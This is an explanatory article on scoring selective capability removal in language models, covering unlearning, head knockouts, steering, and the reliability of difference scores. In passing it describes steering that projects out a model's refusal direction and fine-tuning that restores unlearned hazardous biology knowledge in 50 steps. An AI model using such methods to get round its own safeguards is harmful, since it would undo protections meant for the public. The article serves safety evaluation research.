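# Measuring Selective Capability Removal: The Reliability of Scores That Contrast Target and Collateral Effects

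## Capability removal experiments and how their effects are scored

Selective capability removal is the attempt to take one skill or body of knowledge out of a trained AI model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Most of the research concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Researchers want to remove things such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Some researchers disable parts of a model to learn how it works, much as neurologists learned from patients with brain injuries. If damage in one spot takes away arithmetic and nothing else, that spot probably matters for arithmetic.

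Both groups ultimately need to know whether the target capability declined more than everything else did. Many papers report a contrast score, a single number that compares the two declines. Whether that score should be trusted depends on its inputs and its intended use.

### Unlearning, knockouts and steering

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget specific material. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition: the researcher picks a "forget set" and tries to erase its influence on the model while keeping the model useful for unrelated tasks. A separate "retain set" represents what the model should keep. *LACUNA* (2026) adds that the forgetting should also hold for paraphrases and that the procedure should take fewer resources than retraining. Ideally, the resulting model would match one that had never seen the forget set. Retraining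 an LLM from scratch to check this is rarely feasible, as *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes, so researchers test the model on both sets instead. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues reviewed, 82% used this approach.

In some benchmarks, researchers teach the model invented facts, such as details about 200 fictional authors, and then try to remove some of those facts. In others, they try to remove knowledge the model learned in its original training, a setting that *PreUnlearn* (2026) describes as closer to real deployment.

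The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make the forget text less probable rather than more. It works, but *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes how overshooting can destroy related skills and leave a model that writes gibberish. Gradient difference, a common fix, trains the model normally on the retain set at the same time.

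In a knockout, or ablation, the experimenter switches off a chosen component of a model, which requires no training. The component is often an attention head, one of the small units in each layer of an LLM that carry information from one word of the text to another. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a head's output to zero and record how many accuracy points the model loses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. Knocking out five that their search had picked for mathematics lowered the model's accuracy by 40.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its average on four general tests by 1.0 point.

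Features are a finer target than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once, and researchers can often identify what a feature represents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared how often each feature fired on biology text and on ordinary Wikipedia text, then clamped the biology-specific features to negative values whenever they activated. In other tests of the same autoencoders, they set features to zero. Researchers can also train a model in preparation for a later knockout. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia so that what it learned from biology articles went mostly into a small reserved part of the network, then zeroed that part.

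Steering leaves the parameters alone. As an LLM reads a text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers work from, and many behaviours seem to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. To find the direction for a behaviour such as refusal, researchers average the activations over prompts that bring the behaviour out, do the same for prompts that suppress it, and subtract. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the intervention as

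h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction (scaled to length one), n is a factor that evens out the size of activations between layers, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the behaviour down. One can also remove the direction altogether by projecting it out of the activations, which is how Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, suppress a model's refusals. Results vary a good deal from one input to the next. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering vectors that work on average and yet do nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on particular samples.

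### Why a fall on the target test is not enough

If a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology drops by 25 points, the model may have lost knowledge of the subject or the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

Bair and colleagues found an extreme case of general damage, a broad loss of performance that includes the target. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's mathematics score by 81.3 points, while removing the five maths heads together lowered it by about 50 points on the same pair of tests. The single head is therefore the better find if only the target test counts, but removing it also lowered scores by 63.4 points on programming and 37.9 on the general tests. On one set of programming problems, the model kept returning the same function for checking prime numbers, whatever the question was. On another, it printed strings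 of backticks.

Milder cases are harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues worry that their own method's poor performance on the target material might reflect only "a generally degraded model". *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) has the same problem in a different field. After an ablation, the model's activations predicted human brain recordings less well, but the ablation had also severely damaged the model's ability to predict text. A comparison with random ablations did not fully settle whether the ablation had removed anything specific to predicting brain recordings.

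### Four measurements and two effects

The usual remedy is to give the model a control test as well, on something the intervention should leave alone. Two tests, each taken before and after, make four measurements, and two subtractions turn these into two effects:

- target effect, T = target score before − target score after
- collateral effect, C = control score before − control score after

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common target test in unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It uses questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous expertise. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% (*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, 2025). A lower score means more forgetting. The control is often MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects. *EvoMU* (2026), for instance, defines forgetting as the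 drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and reports MMLU accuracy beside it.

Take an invented but ordinary case. Target accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.45, and control accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. Then T = 0.25 and C = 0.03. A difference score subtracts one from the other and gives 0.22. A ratio score divides them and gives 8.3. Now let the measured value of C be off by two points in either direction:

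| C | Difference, T − C | Ratio, T / C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 8.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 |

The difference changes by two points, the same amount as the error. The ratio runs from 5 to 25, and a reader who saw only the ratio would think these were very different interventions. The ratio can be even more sensitive with real data. For the five maths heads, C was 1.0 point with a standard deviation of 0.8 across three random seeds. Within one standard deviation, the ratio ranges from about 23 to about 200, and calculating a valid interval for such a ratio takes special methods. C can also be negative. When Bair and colleagues knocked out maths heads chosen by a rival search method, the general average rose by 4.7 points, so the ratio is negative for what looks like an excellent result.

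*SCALPEL* (2026) reports scores before and after removal for both the target task and overall capability. On language generation, one of its 24 target tasks, accuracy fell from 100.0% to 77.8%, while the overall capability score fell from 0.497 to 0.415. The difference between the two drops is about 0.14 and their ratio is 2.7, so the removal was not very selective. The paper lists language generation among the tasks where the method may have removed too much.

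The target effect, T, usually comes from one test or a small group of tests. The collateral effect, C, depends much more on what the experimenter decides to count. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, scores an attention head by the damage to the target family of prompts minus the largest damage to any other family. For one set of five heads, these were 1.875 and 0.486 nats (a unit of log-probability), giving a score of 1.389. Siu and colleagues instead take the root mean square of the changes on all the other safety tests, so improvements count as drift as well as declines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds its retain set partly from general text and partly from text close to the target, such as harmless academic writing when the target is WMDP. Including material close to the target matters because it is often damaged. Thaker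 and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, such as linking forget and retain material, and in some cases found far more damage to retained knowledge than the original tests had shown.

T and C also depend on the strength of the intervention. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods and found that the wanted effect and the side effects generally increase together with strength. One pair of T and C therefore describes a method at only one strength, called its operating point.

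### Measurement error and reliability

The terms for describing noise in test scores come from psychology. The true score is the average score a test would give over endless runs, each with fresh questions of the same kind and fresh random seeds. The measurement error is the difference between one run's score and the true score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 0.65, the standard error is about 0.015. C involves two accuracies, and if their errors are independent, its standard error is about 0.021. The two-point error in the table above is therefore realistic for a test of 1,000 questions.

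Asking the same questions before and after removal usually reduces the standard error of C, because questions that were easy before tend to be easy after, so some of the sampling error cancels. Both *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend such paired comparisons. If 5% of the questions flip from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, C is still 0.03 but its standard error falls to about 0.008. Some papers now report a spread with every figure, as *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) does. For gradient difference on one model, it reports WMDP accuracies between 40.7 and 42.1, each plus or minus about one point, and retained utility of 91.2 ± 1.1. Published error bars may still be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from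 typical LLM evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Reliability is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in a group of scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. Suppose several unlearning methods have true difference scores with a standard deviation of 0.04, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. Reliability is then 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0004), or 0.8. If the true scores were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.02, reliability would fall to 0.5 even though the standard error is the same. A difference score can also be less reliable than either of the two effects it compares, according to a formula that psychologists have long debated.

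In psychology, the scores usually belong to people, and a researcher can draw several hundred people from a population. In an AI experiment, the scores belong to whatever the researcher wants to compare, such as the eight unlearning methods that Dorna and colleagues benchmark, the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or the more than 200 autoencoders in *SAEBench*. This makes reliability harder to interpret. The eight methods, for example, are not really a sample from any population, so a reliability computed from them depends heavily on which eight they are.

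One way to estimate reliability is to split the test items into two halves, score everything on each half, and check how well the scores agree. Ong and colleagues did something similar. They measured how steering each behaviour changes 67 behaviours, rebuilt the full table of effects from two separate sets of prompts, and found rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86 on their three models. These correlations are respectable, but they apply to single effects, not to a contrast between two.

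### Ranking, detecting selectivity and deciding on release

People use contrast scores for three quite different jobs, and the same error can be fatal to one and harmless to another.

Ranking methods requires more reliability from a contrast score than any other use. Suppose the method in the worked example, with a difference score of 0.22, has a rival at 0.20. With 1,000 questions per test and no pairing, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap is only weak evidence that the first method is better. Published gaps can be just as narrow. In the benchmark by Dorna and colleagues, SimNPO came first with 0.53 on a composite of forgetting, privacy and utility, while RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, scored 0.52. Their utility scores were much further apart, at 1.00 and 0.61. Dorna and colleagues warn that a different ranking scheme can produce a very different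 order.

Detecting whether an effect is selective can be much easier than ranking methods by how selective they are. A difference of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.03 is about seven standard errors above zero. If the two tests are equally sensitive to damage, which is a large assumption, that intervention damaged its target more than the control. This would be true even if every rival method had the same true score, which would make the ranking's reliability zero. Ong and colleagues test for side effects in this way. They divide each estimated effect by its standard error, correct for the large number of pairs they test, and find significant side effects in 33 to 50% of pairs. The median significant effect changed a rating on a four-point scale by 0.20 to 0.25, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. Quirke uses the selectivity score both to rank the heads within a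 model and to sort 18 combinations of model and task into 13 with a cleanly selective set of heads, two with broader damage and three that fail.

Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires knowing how much of the hazardous capability remains and how easily someone could restore the rest. The model in the worked example still answers 45% of the hazardous questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. Neither 0.22 nor 8.3 reflects this, and a model that went from 0.95 to 0.70 on the same questions would have the same T. Li and colleagues warned that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps of further training to return to the original level on biology, compared with 350 with their own method.

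## The case for subtracting collateral damage from the target effect

The argument for difference scores starts with the meaning of "selective." If it means that the target capability fell further than other capabilities did, then T − C measures how much further.

In one experiment in *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the control changed the conclusion. The experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, and treated 20 of them as people who want their details removed. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had learned ten facts about each of the 20. The researchers used gradient ascent to remove five of each author's ten facts and checked whether the other five were lost too. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers before the removal and after 60 steps.

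| Facts | Before | After | Drop | Drop minus retain-set drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed for removal | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.683 | 0.346 |
| Same people, not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.372 | 0.035 |
| Other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.337 | – |

The model lost almost as much on authors it was not meant to forget as it did on the unlisted facts in the second row. Subtracting that general damage leaves only 0.035, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the unlisted facts merely degraded along with everything else. Without the subtraction, the second row would look like forgetting that had spread from the listed facts to the unlisted ones.

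A difference score also penalises methods that forget by badly damaging the model. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tested how well eight unlearning methods could remove 5% of the TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama. One method, JensUn, scored a perfect 100 for forgetting but destroyed 97.3% of the model's performance on the authors it should have kept. It ranked first of the eight on forgetting alone, but subtracting the damage left it with 2.7, the lowest score.

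### Four versions of the subtraction

Researchers write the subtraction in different ways, which affects what a high score means.

Kim and colleagues work with loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. Their score is the rise in loss on the forget data minus the rise in loss on the retain data, and they estimate both from gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a loss fastest. Let g_F be the gradient for the forget data and g_R the gradient for the retain data. A gradient-ascent step of size η then raises the forget loss by about η‖g_F‖² and the retain loss by about η⟨g_F, g_R⟩, where the angle brackets (an inner product) measure how far the two directions agree. The difference is

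E ≈ η(‖g_F‖² − ⟨g_F, g_R⟩)

If a step affects only the target, the second term is zero, and dividing E by η‖g_F‖² gives a score of 1. Three ways of compiling the list of facts to forget scored 0.57, 0.97 and 0.97. A score of 0.57 means that loss on the retain data rises 43% as fast as loss on the forget data. The approximation holds for a single small step, so it predicts the direction of the damage better than the final amount.

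Yüce and colleagues measure both effects as fractions of the original score:

- forget quality = 1 − (forget-set score after ÷ before)
- retain degradation = 1 − (retain-set score after ÷ before)
- unlearning quality = forget quality − retain degradation

The measure uses fractions because models start from different levels. A final forget-set score of 0.2 is excellent for a model that began at 0.9 but mediocre for one that began at 0.4. A second AI model grades the answers. The forget-set score counts the most revealing answer to any rewording of a question, while the retain-set score uses the average.

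*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies which parameters an unlearning method should change, and scores each finished model by J, its forgetting gain minus its collateral damage. As described earlier, Quirke subtracts the damage to the worst-hit control family from the target damage.

The scores also differ in how they handle improvements. When a knockout makes a model slightly better at every control task, Quirke's collateral term is negative, which raises the selectivity. For the heads that Quirke selected for factual recall in Llama, the target damage was 0.271 and the selectivity was 0.278. Yüce and colleagues set negative values to zero because, they argue, accidental gains are usually grader noise. That is reasonable for each effect, but they also set negative final differences to zero, which discards information. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter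 Llama, gradient difference had a forget quality of 24.2 and a retain degradation of 24.7 on one task, and JensUn had 5.0 and 15.6 on another. Both get an unlearning quality of zero, although the differences are −0.5 and −10.6.

### Ranking and tuning with one number

Scoring forgetting and collateral damage separately often leaves the ranking of methods undecided. Yüce and colleagues propose a method called ATWU, which learns which words of the forget text to suppress. When they removed 10% of the authors from the larger Llama, ATWU produced more forgetting than RMU (95.2 against 87.2) but also more collateral damage (3.5 against 1.3). Unlearning quality, which subtracts the second score from the first, ranks ATWU higher, at 91.7 to 85.9. Yüce and colleagues defend the single number because, they argue, a method should get no credit for lowering the forget score by degrading the whole model.

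A drawback of subtraction is that it fixes the relative weight of the two effects, so one point of retain loss always cancels one point of forgetting. Someone who cares more about collateral damage could use T − λC with λ above 1. In this case ATWU stays ahead of RMU until λ reaches about 3.6, so the ranking does not depend on the exact weight.

Automated tuning adds to the need for a single number, because a standard search over settings has to maximise one. Grading one full evaluation cost Yüce and colleagues about $180, so they tuned on a cheaper score. On TOFU they tried 50 settings per method and scored each by how much better the model could reproduce the retained answers word for word than the forgotten ones. Because the "before" scores are the same in every trial, this gap between "after" scores equals T − C plus a constant and ranks the settings exactly as T − C would. With this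 tuning, RMU did much better than in an earlier comparison, where it had trailed several other methods.

Yüce and colleagues overrode the search's choice once. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, the top setting for a method called SatImp scored 0.617 on related facts and 0.132 on the target facts, a gap of 0.485. They judged the forgetting inadequate and chose the runner-up, which scored 0.533 and 0.069. The top setting had a larger gap because it did less damage to the related facts, even though it left more of the target in place.

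### When subtraction cancels measurement error

The statistical argument for subtraction is that errors common to T and C drop out. If T is off by e_T and C by e_C, the difference is off by e_T − e_C. Squaring that and averaging over many repetitions gives

Var(T − C) = Var(T) + Var(C) − 2Cov(T, C)

The covariance, Cov(T, C), is positive when the two errors tend to go the same way. Suppose T and C each have a standard error of 0.02:

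| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of T − C |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |

So the difference is noisier than T alone unless the correlation exceeds 0.5.

The correlation depends on where the errors come from. T and C usually come from different questions, so errors from the draw of biology questions are unrelated to errors from the draw of general ones and do not cancel. Errors from the training run are more likely to cancel. If a random seed makes one unlearning run more aggressive, T and C both rise, and subtraction removes the part of the increase they share. If T rises by 0.04 and C by 0.01, an error of 0.03 remains. Using the same prompts for T and C can increase the error. If T and C track two rival answers to one question, probability lost by one answer may go to the other, so the errors have opposite signs and subtraction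 adds them together.

Sharing helps more reliably when researchers compare two methods. If both methods start from the same unmodified model and face the same questions, the "before" scores cancel, because T for method A minus T for method B is just the target score after B minus the target score after A. Much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels too. Qian and colleagues compare methods this way on the LACUNA benchmark, where the task is to remove personal details such as phone numbers. The methods share the type of data, the unlearning objective, the random seed, the number of adjustable parameters and the evaluator. For each run, the researchers subtract one method's J from the other's, and then they average the differences.

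How much noise this removes seems to depend on how similar the two runs are. In one comparison, both runs resumed from the same checkpoint at step 160 of 200, with the same data order and random numbers still to come. One kept adjusting the same parameters and the other could swap some of them. J was about 102. The gap was exactly zero in the six runs without a swap and averaged 0.33 in the other six. (It could not have been negative, because the procedure kept whichever continuation had the higher J, and picking the best of several noisy scores brings a bias of its own.)

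Sharing only the seed helped much less. The gap against Projected Causal, a rival method that adjusted different parameters from the start, was +17.0 on one seed and −10.3 on another, both for driver's licence details. The average gap had been +0.014 over nine earlier runs on three types of data. When Qian and colleagues left out each run in turn, the average ranged from −1.64 to +1.01. Nine runs on new seeds then gave an average of −0.86. They consider it unsettled which method is better on these data. The rival did so much better on a fourth type, birth cities, that it led by 7.1 over all four.

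Some of their other comparisons have 95% intervals. A simpler version of their method beat one competitor by 0.99 (0.71 to 1.27) and Projected Causal by 0.25 (−0.11 to 0.61). Only the first lead is clear, because the second interval includes zero.

All of these ranges describe the gap between two methods. None of the four studies reports any uncertainty for the contrast score of a single model. Quirke gives no intervals for the selectivities, which are based on 25 questions per task family. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation once. Kim and colleagues report a spread over three seeds, but only for the component measures, and calculating the spread of the difference would also require the covariance.

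Gradient ascent on TOFU with the correct forget set reduced the probability of the correct answers from 0.990 to 0.303 ± 0.019 on the forget set and from 0.989 to 0.331 ± 0.021 on the retain set, so T − C is only 0.029. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.028, and T − C is about one standard deviation above zero. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is about 0.002, and T − C is more than ten standard deviations above zero. Anyone with the three pairs of results could calculate the actual standard deviation by subtracting within each seed.

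### Quirke's screen of attention heads

Quirke applied the worst-control score to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and six families of short questions: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and plain facts. For each of the 18 combinations of model and target, Quirke knocked out candidate heads and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell in every family, then knocked out the five most selective heads as a set. Thirteen of the 18 sets counted as cleanly selective. The table gives nine of the results, in nats.

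| Model and target | Target damage | Largest control damage | Selectivity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | clean |
| Mistral, dates | 0.901 | 0.068 | 0.833 | clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | clean |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.364 | 0.051 | 0.313 | clean |
| Llama, times | 0.763 | 0.454 | 0.309 | clean |
| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | broader damage |
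| Llama, arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 | 0.161 | clean |
| Qwen, facts | 0.403 | 0.282 | 0.122 | broader damage |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | not selective |

The last row makes the strongest case for the subtraction. Mistral's arithmetic set did the third-most target damage of the sets with published figures, but it damaged another family just as much. Most of the effect seems to come from one head in the first layer, which alone causes 0.877 nats of damage on arithmetic and has a selectivity of 0.001. In a search by target damage alone, that head would have looked like an important part of how Mistral does arithmetic.

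The verdicts are harder to follow than the scores. Mistral's digits set does not count as clean at 0.303, although Llama's times set does at 0.309 and its arithmetic set does at only 0.161. Llama's dates set also counts as clean, despite 0.721 nats of damage to another family. Dividing the columns instead of subtracting them would produce yet another order. Quirke describes two of the three failures only in words ("large" damage, "low" selectivity), so readers cannot check them.

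Quirke compared the selected sets of heads with random sets, and the selected sets clearly did better in every case checked. But one set, Qwen's arithmetic heads, was no longer selective when Quirke had the model write out its answers and tested it on a wider set of controls. Removing the five heads turned 10.0% of the arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with 17.5% of the answers in the worst-hit control. A set of heads for digits in Llama passed the same test, with 7.5% on the target and 2.5% on the worst-hit control. The finding that Qwen's arithmetic set is selective therefore applies to log-probabilities on the original controls and is weak evidence about arithmetic in general.

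### The worst control and the average control

Subtracting the largest control damage, rather than the average, prevents unharmed skills from hiding one that was badly damaged. Quirke publishes only the largest figure for each set, but suppose that Mistral's arithmetic knockout had left the other four control families unharmed. The average control damage would be 0.19, and subtracting it would give a selectivity of 0.76 instead of −0.002. An experimenter could lower the average further, to 0.06, by adding ten control families that were never at risk, but this would not lower the maximum.

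Qian and colleagues take a similar precaution when they choose which parameters to adjust. They predict the damage to the retain data and to a separate set of protected behaviours, and subtract whichever is larger. (They then divide the result by a measure of nonspecific change, so their selection rule is part difference and part ratio.)

The maximum includes damage only if at least one control measures it. On the larger Llama, with 10% of the authors to remove, JensUn reached an unlearning quality of 88.3, second to ATWU. Its forget quality was 98.0 and its average loss on the retain set was 9.6. But the model had become highly repetitive. A grader also compared its answers to ordinary requests with the original model's, and its win rate was 11%, where 50% would mean no change. Yüce and colleagues report these checks separately and name RMU as the runner-up, despite its lower unlearning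 quality. If the win rate had counted as a control, its 78% fall would have been the largest collateral effect, and JensUn's score would have been 20.

Subtracting the damage on the worst control also introduces a statistical bias. A control is more likely to rank worst when measurement error inflates its damage, so the largest measured damage tends to be an overestimate. Suppose five controls have no real damage, independent errors and a standard error of 0.03 each. The largest measured damage will average about 0.035, rising to about 0.046 with ten controls. The mean of the five has no such bias, and its standard error is only 0.013. The bias shrinks when one control is clearly worse than the rest. Because it makes interventions look less selective than they are, it is the safer direction of error for a claim of selectivity. However, scores based on five controls are not directly comparable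 with scores based on ten.

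## The case against difference scores: they can be less reliable than their parts

Ranking unlearning methods by selectivity, T − C, can be unreliable even when T and C each have a reliability of 0.9. If the methods that remove more of the target also tend to do more collateral damage, the reliability of the difference can easily fall to 0.5, and in the worst case to zero. Psychologists explained why decades ago, mostly while studying how much pupils gain between tests taken before and after a course.

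### Deriving the formula

Write each measured effect as a true effect plus an error, T = t + e_T and C = c + e_C, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the true effects and to each other. Let σ_T and σ_C be the standard deviations of the measured effects across methods, and let r be the correlation between T and C across methods. (The correlation in the previous section was between errors in repeated measurements of one method.)

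Reliability is the real share of the variance, so the variance of t is R_T σ_T², where R_T is the reliability of T, and the variance of c is R_C σ_C². The measured difference has the variance

Var(T − C) = σ_T² + σ_C² − 2rσ_Tσ_C

Independent errors add nothing to the covariance of T and C, so t and c have the same covariance as T and C do. The true difference therefore has the variance

Var(t − c) = R_Tσ_T² + R_Cσ_C² − 2rσ_Tσ_C

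The reliability of T − C is the second expression divided by the first. When T and C have equal variances, the σ's cancel and leave

reliability of T − C = (R̄ − r) / (1 − r)

where R̄ is the mean of the two reliabilities.

With R̄ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the reliability of the difference score is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If T and C each have a standard deviation of 0.10 across methods, each has a real variance of 0.009 and an error variance of 0.001. Subtracting C from T removes what the true effects share, which reduces the real variance to 0.002. The errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 0.002.

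*Psychometric Tests* (2026) gives a formula that relates reliability to ranking mistakes. If scores follow a normal distribution, two separate evaluations with reliability R put a random pair of methods in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(R)/π. The table applies this formula to components with reliabilities of 0.9.

| r between T and C | Reliability of T − C | Chance that two evaluations agree on a pair |
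|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% |

A coin toss would agree half the time. The last row shows the highest possible measured correlation, because error keeps the correlation between two effects with reliabilities of 0.9 from exceeding 0.9. At that point the true effects are perfectly correlated and every method has the same true difference, so the methods can't be ranked by it.

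The difference score is more reliable when C varies much less than T. If r is still 0.8 and both reliabilities are still 0.9, but C has a standard deviation of only 0.03, the full formula gives 0.82. This is one reason later writers, including Williams and Zimmerman (1996) in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, defended difference scores. But in this example T − C correlates at 0.97 with T alone, so the difference is reliable mainly because subtracting C has hardly changed the ranking.

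The "before" scores within T and C cancel when every method starts from the same unmodified model, but they add noise when removals are compared across different models, because each model has its own starting score.

### Errors that T and C share

The formula assumes that the errors in T and C are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same training run. Williams and Zimmerman pointed out in *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* (1977) that this assumption does not follow from defining the true score as an average over repeated measurements.

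Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, call two measurements "linked" if they share conditions that could push both of them off, such as the same sitting or the same observer. For linked measurements with equal variances, their formula becomes

reliability of T − C = (R̄ − r_separate) / (1 − r_linked)

Here r_linked is the correlation between T and C from the same run, and r_separate is the correlation between T from one run and C from another. A researcher who trains every method on two seeds can calculate both.

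With r_separate = 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.9 again, if the errors in T and C correlate at 0.5, r_linked is 0.85 and the reliability of the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Putting 0.85 into the simple formula would give 0.33, half the correct value. If the errors correlate at −0.5, r_linked is 0.75 and the reliability drops to 0.4. Cronbach and Furby's example of a negative link is a test that scores reading speed and comprehension on the same passage, where a reader can raise one score at the expense of the other.

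High reliability can also be misleading. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, a tutorial on the reliability of physiological recordings, warn that errors that persist across measurements look like stable differences between people. Split-half reliability has the same weakness in unlearning experiments. Suppose a lucky random seed gives one method an unusually high T − C. Both halves of the test questions go to the same trained model, so the score is high on both, and the calculation counts the luck as a real advantage of the method. Detecting this error requires a second training run.

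### Why r may be high in removal experiments

T and C generally increase together with the strength of an intervention. If ten published methods differ mostly in strength, T and C will be highly correlated across them. Subtracting one score from the other then removes the differences in strength, which may be most of the real variance, but keeps all the independent error.

The same thing can happen when researchers choose which parts of a model to intervene on. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) ranks attention heads by the risk that steering them will draw the model's attention away from the text it should be using. Steering the high-risk heads changed behaviour more effectively than steering heads chosen by another criterion, but it also reduced general performance more.

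Across the nine sets of heads in the table from Quirke, target damage and the largest control damage have a correlation of 0.57, which is a rough estimate of r. If both measurements had reliabilities of 0.9, the selectivities would have a reliability of about 0.80. If the reliabilities were 0.7, which is possible with 25 questions per family, it would be 0.39. With only nine sets, though, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The sets also come from three models and several targets, so they are a poor guide to how T and C are related among rival methods for the same job.

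### The reliability paradox

Hundreds of psychology experiments use a difference between two conditions as their measure. To test whether such differences can reliably distinguish one person from another, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of students (50, 62 and 42 people) and repeated them about three weeks later. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while the symbols around it point the same way or the opposite way, and the score is how much the conflicting symbols slow them down. In the Stroop task, they name the colour a word is printed in, when the word may spell a different colour.

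Hedge and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The table gives reaction-time results for the five tasks that compare two conditions. The other two tasks, go/no-go and stop-signal, measure how well people hold back a response.

| Task | Faster condition | Slower condition | Difference |
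|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, first group | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker, second group | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop, first group | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stroop, second group | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Posner (helpful or misleading cue) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SNARC (small and large numbers, left and right hand) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Navon (large letters or the small letters that form them) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0 |

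The difference is less reliable than either part in every row, though the individual figures are imprecise because each row has only about 40 to 57 people. For example, the 95% interval for the first flanker difference is 0.12 to 0.61.

The low reliability of the flanker difference score had little to do with large errors. In the first group, the typical error was 24 milliseconds for the faster condition, 32 for the slower one and only 15 for the difference. Independent errors would have given 40 for the difference, so most of the error was shared and cancelled. But subtraction removed an even larger share of the real variation. If we ignore any general drift between sessions, the published figures imply that people's true reaction times had a standard deviation of 40 to 45 milliseconds in the two conditions, while the standard deviation of their true flanker costs was only about 12, which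 is smaller than the typical error of 15.

These tasks are unreliable for ranking people for the same reason that they are dependable in experiments: people differ little in the size of the effect. If conflicting arrows slow everyone down by about the same amount, an experimenter can detect the average effect more easily, but it is harder to tell which people are most distractible. In the Navon task, people's tendency to process the large letter faster was highly robust and about the same size in each session, but its retest reliability was zero.

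Likewise, eight unlearning methods can all be clearly selective while the same data give almost no indication of which is the most selective.

Other studies have found the same combination. Ivanov, Theeuwes and Bogaerts (2023), in *Reliability of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning*, tested whether people learn to ignore a place on the screen where distractions often appear. The group clearly did, but among the 77 people who returned after two months, individual scores correlated weakly or not at all with the earlier ones. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reported reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for reaction times in the separate Stroop conditions, but 0.02 to 0.25 for scores that contrasted the conditions. However, the conventional formula used to calculate those low figures would underestimate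 reliability if a child's slow spells affected all the conditions at once.

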